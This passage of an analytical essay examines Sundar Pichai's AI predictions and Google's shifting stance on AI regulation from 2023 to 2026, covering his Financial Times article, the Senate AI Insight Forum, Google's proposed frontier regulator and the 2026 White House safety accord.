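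He did not say how much progress he expected or by when, so the prediction is hard to test. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one part of the problem, how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions not answered correctly where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. If a model fails on 30 questions out of 100, a rate of 10% means that it gave three false answers and admitted 27 times that it did not know.

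The test did not exist in 2023, so the first version of Bard has no score to compare with those of later models. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. Language models still hallucinate in 2026, so nobody has solved the problem in the sense Pelley asked about.

He also predicted that radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, would within "five to 10 years" have an AI "collaborator" that put the most serious cases first and pointed out things they might have missed. That period runs from April 2028 to April 2033, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

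It was a safe prediction, because the technology was already in use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Viz.ai to sell software that alerts specialists to possible strokes on brain scans. Four months after the interview, Kristina Lång and colleagues published early results in *The Lancet Oncology* from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women. The AI in the trial sorted scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, much as Pichai had described, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without lowering the number of cancers they found. It is not yet clear whether most radiologists will be working with such a system every day by 2033.

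## Calls for regulation: the Financial Times article and the Senate forum

On 22 May 2023, five weeks after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the Financial Times published an article by Pichai arguing for regulation, under the headline "Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters". He was visiting Europe that week, three weeks before the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, a law that puts stricter rules on riskier uses of AI. When Google made Bard more widely available earlier that month, it left out the European Union.

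### What Pichai asked for in the article

The headline is stronger than the article, whose full text appears in Today in the Markets' *Google CEO*. Pichai complained that some people had reduced the moment to "just a competitive AI race". He wrote that Google had been putting AI into its products for over a decade and cared deeply about doing so, but that "what matters even more is the race to build AI responsibly". A chief executive could believe that and still care a great deal about beating OpenAI. Newspaper editors usually write headlines, so the article's weaker wording is the better guide to what he thought.

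Pichai described Google's approach in three parts. The first was bold innovation, and his examples included flood forecasts, translation for Ukrainian refugees and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The second was responsibility. He cited Google's 2018 AI principles and the Universal Translator, an experimental tool that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lips to the new words. Google had given the translator only to authorised partners because "bad actors" might misuse it. He did not mention Bard.

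The third part was working with others, including governments. He recalled his 2020 call for regulation and wrote that AI was still "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". He had used almost the same words on *Hard Fork* in March, as Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted the United States and Europe to create "robust, pro-innovation frameworks" together, and he thought lawmakers could build on existing rules.

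Pichai proposed few, if any, specific rules, so a government could have followed his advice by passing either a strict law or a very mild one. He did not say whether companies should need a licence, whether outsiders should test models before release, who would enforce the rules or who should pay when AI causes harm. He also did not ask governments to arrange a pause.

OpenAI was more specific that month. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI's leaders called on governments to work together to manage the risk of "superintelligence", according to Fortune. Six days earlier, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In comments to the US Commerce Department in June, however, Google opposed a "Department of AI" and said existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards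 and Technology. Pichai had left this position out of his article.

### The extinction statement and the summer's promises

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune noted that senior executives at Google and Microsoft had joined the warning. Google's signatories included Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Manyika, who had appeared with Pichai on *60 Minutes*. Altman and Amodei also signed, but Pichai did not.

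Pichai did not sign the statement, so it cannot be cited as his view, but the missing signature proves little. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign either, and the head of a large listed company has reasons to avoid the word "extinction" whatever he privately believes. Pichai had already told *Hard Fork* that human extinction was somewhere on the spectrum of possibilities.

On 21 July Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which said the commitments were meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The companies promised to let insiders and outsiders test their models, protect the models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-made content and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The promises about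 particular models applied only to future models more powerful than the best existing ones, which included Google's PaLM 2, so the testing promise did not apply retroactively to Bard.

Five days later, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. In a later Financial Times article, *AI can strengthen cyber defences, not just break them down*, Pichai wrote that such forums would "play an important role in sharing new approaches that work".

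Google was slow to keep the reporting promise in at least one case. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In the meantime, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental", the same word Google had used to defend Bard's launch two years earlier.

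### Behind closed doors in the Senate

On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the AI Insight Forum, a series of nine closed meetings meant to prepare senators to write AI laws. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators, about two-thirds of the Senate, at the first meeting. The guests included Pichai, Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, and leaders of unions and civil rights groups.

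Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, followed by a group discussion. In the New York Times article *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge 'Getting This Right'*, Kang (2023) reported that Musk warned of "civilizational risks" while Pichai highlighted AI's potential to solve health and energy problems. The contrast is telling because Pichai could have picked any subject. But Kang's one-line summary cannot cover everything he said, and the rest is hard to learn because the forum was held behind closed doors.

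Outside the room, Pichai declined to discuss specifics. He told reporters it was important that government play a role, "both on the innovation side and building the right safeguards", and called the discussion productive.

Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them, including Pichai, raised a hand. Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed the licences that some other companies favoured, and the guests differed over whether Congress should create a new agency. An attendee quoted anonymously by Fortune said they came closer to agreement on independent assessments of AI systems. Pichai's raised hand does not show which of these rules he would have accepted.

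The secrecy annoyed senators of both parties. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and asked why Congress would invite monopolists to give it tips in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attended but told reporters she did not understand why "the press has been barred from this meeting" (Michigan Public, 2023). Senators could not question the guests, so Pichai faced less scrutiny than he had from Pelley on television.

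Other critics objected to the guest list. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the industry's power, put the guests' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Miller estimated that around 60% of the guests came from well-known technology companies. But Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, thought the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be". She used her time to talk about harms that AI was already causing.

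Ed Stackhouse, who rated the quality and accuracy of Bard's answers, had also come to Washington that day. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023), he wrote that he earned $14.50 an hour for this work and told lawmakers, "don't trust Google, trust Google workers". He was speaking for a union with its own dispute with Google, but he had first-hand knowledge of Bard's faults that few of the executives in the room could have had.

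### What the forum led to

Schumer made a good argument for binding rules that day. He said many of the companies had accepted the White House commitments, but "rogue companies" would not, and they would drag the others down to "the lowest common denominator" (Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Pichai had described the same collective action problem in March, but he was discussing a pause rather than safety rules.

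The forum did not produce such rules. In May 2024 Schumer and his three co-hosts published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence and left most of the legislation to Senate committees. Schumer said a guest at the first forum had already asked for $32 billion. The roadmap was far more definite about innovation than about safeguards, the two roles Pichai had mentioned to reporters. By late 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI.

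California tried to go further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. Google wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, with concerns. Anthropic had concerns too, but after Wiener amended the bill, it concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

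### Pichai's message in 2025 and early 2026

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Pichai had cited these principles in the Financial Times as evidence of Google's responsibility. Companies can have good reasons to change their policies, but Google could drop this promise without anyone else's approval, which is a weakness of every rule a company sets for itself.

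Days later Pichai spoke at a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Google published Pichai's speech as *The AI Action Summit*, subtitled "A golden age of innovation". He talked at length about Google's chips, its Gemini models and its seven products with more than 2 billion users.

He was more direct about regulation on *Fox News Sunday* late that year. He said more than 1,000 AI bills were going through state legislatures, and that the differing rules could make it harder for American companies to compete with China. He wanted national rules and said the country had to "get the balance right", according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. A company that operates in 50 states can fairly complain about 50 sets of rules, but Congress had not passed a national law to replace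 them, so blocking the state laws then would have left fewer rules overall.

Pichai's idea of responsibility covered more than safety. In the "Be responsible" section of a February 2026 speech in India, which Google published as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, he called for investment in computing and internet connections so that poorer countries would not miss out. He also discussed AI's effects on work.

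### Google's own plan for a regulator

The Trump administration had opposed most AI safety rules, but it began to change course in May 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate some of their models before release, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump was also considering an executive order on government review of the most advanced models. He put off signing it on 21 May because he feared it might "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), but issued an order in June.

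That same month, Google published its most detailed proposal, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The paper repeated Pichai's line about regulating AI well but, unlike Pichai in 2023, also described a regulator. A "frontier AI regulatory organization" would set safety standards for the most advanced models. The industry would pay for it, a federal agency would oversee it, and its board would include both independent directors and company representatives. Google modeled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

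In the plan's first stage, each company would publish its own safety framework, and auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a significantly new model, the company would also have to attest that it had followed the framework. In the second stage, once the regulator had agreed on technical standards, auditors could test the models against them.

The first stage is much weaker than the second. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, it could do so and still pass the audit. Companies could also fix problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the regulator in confidence. Google's reasons for secrecy are partly sound, since a public list of security holes would help attackers, but the public would have to take the regulator's word that the audits had worked.

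It is also unclear how much of the plan would be compulsory. Google compared its proposed regulator to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" when he introduced the plan (*Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, 2026). Hassabis proposed a similar standards body in July, led by the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026).

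### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Pichai and the heads of other leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to internal risk reviews, outside evaluators and independent reviews by their boards. Pichai called it "historic and consequential" and said the president had asked the industry "to step up", according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). He compared the new processes to large companies' financial controls.

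Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", which is accurate, because it created no regulator and no standard that a court could enforce. The comparison with financial controls therefore holds only in part, since American companies must by law maintain those controls, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Amodei, who also attended, was more cautious than Pichai and said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

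### Steady support, or support only in general?

On a charitable reading, Pichai wanted the same thing throughout. From 2020 to 2026 he asked for rules that balance benefits against harms and build on existing law. He began before ChatGPT gave him a competitive reason to, and Google eventually filled in many of the details he had left out. Google also accepted some outside rules. In July 2025, although Walker warned that the AI Act could slow Europe down, Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. In the 2026 white paper, Google said it had backed state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports.

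The less charitable reading is that Google supported regulation in general but resisted specific proposals. It opposed a new AI agency in 2023, raised objections to SB 1047 in 2024 and complained about state laws in 2025. The rules it supported mostly required things it was already doing. Google noted that most leading laboratories already had the kind of framework it wanted the law to require. Google was not alone in being vague. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared recent statements by Google and four other companies and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

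The second reading fits the record better, but Pichai may still have been sincere. Someone can want regulation and still find fault with every bill that would cost his company money. Laws that require what companies already do are also worth having, because they stop a company from quietly abandoning the practice, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

The regulator Google has since proposed would have had no say in the launch of Bard, which Bard's own reviewers opposed. Google suggests a starting threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, and it trained the full version of LaMDA with about 3.5 × 10^23, nearly 300 times fewer. A later threshold would be based on abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Existing law would cover bad advice about landing a plane or scuba diving.
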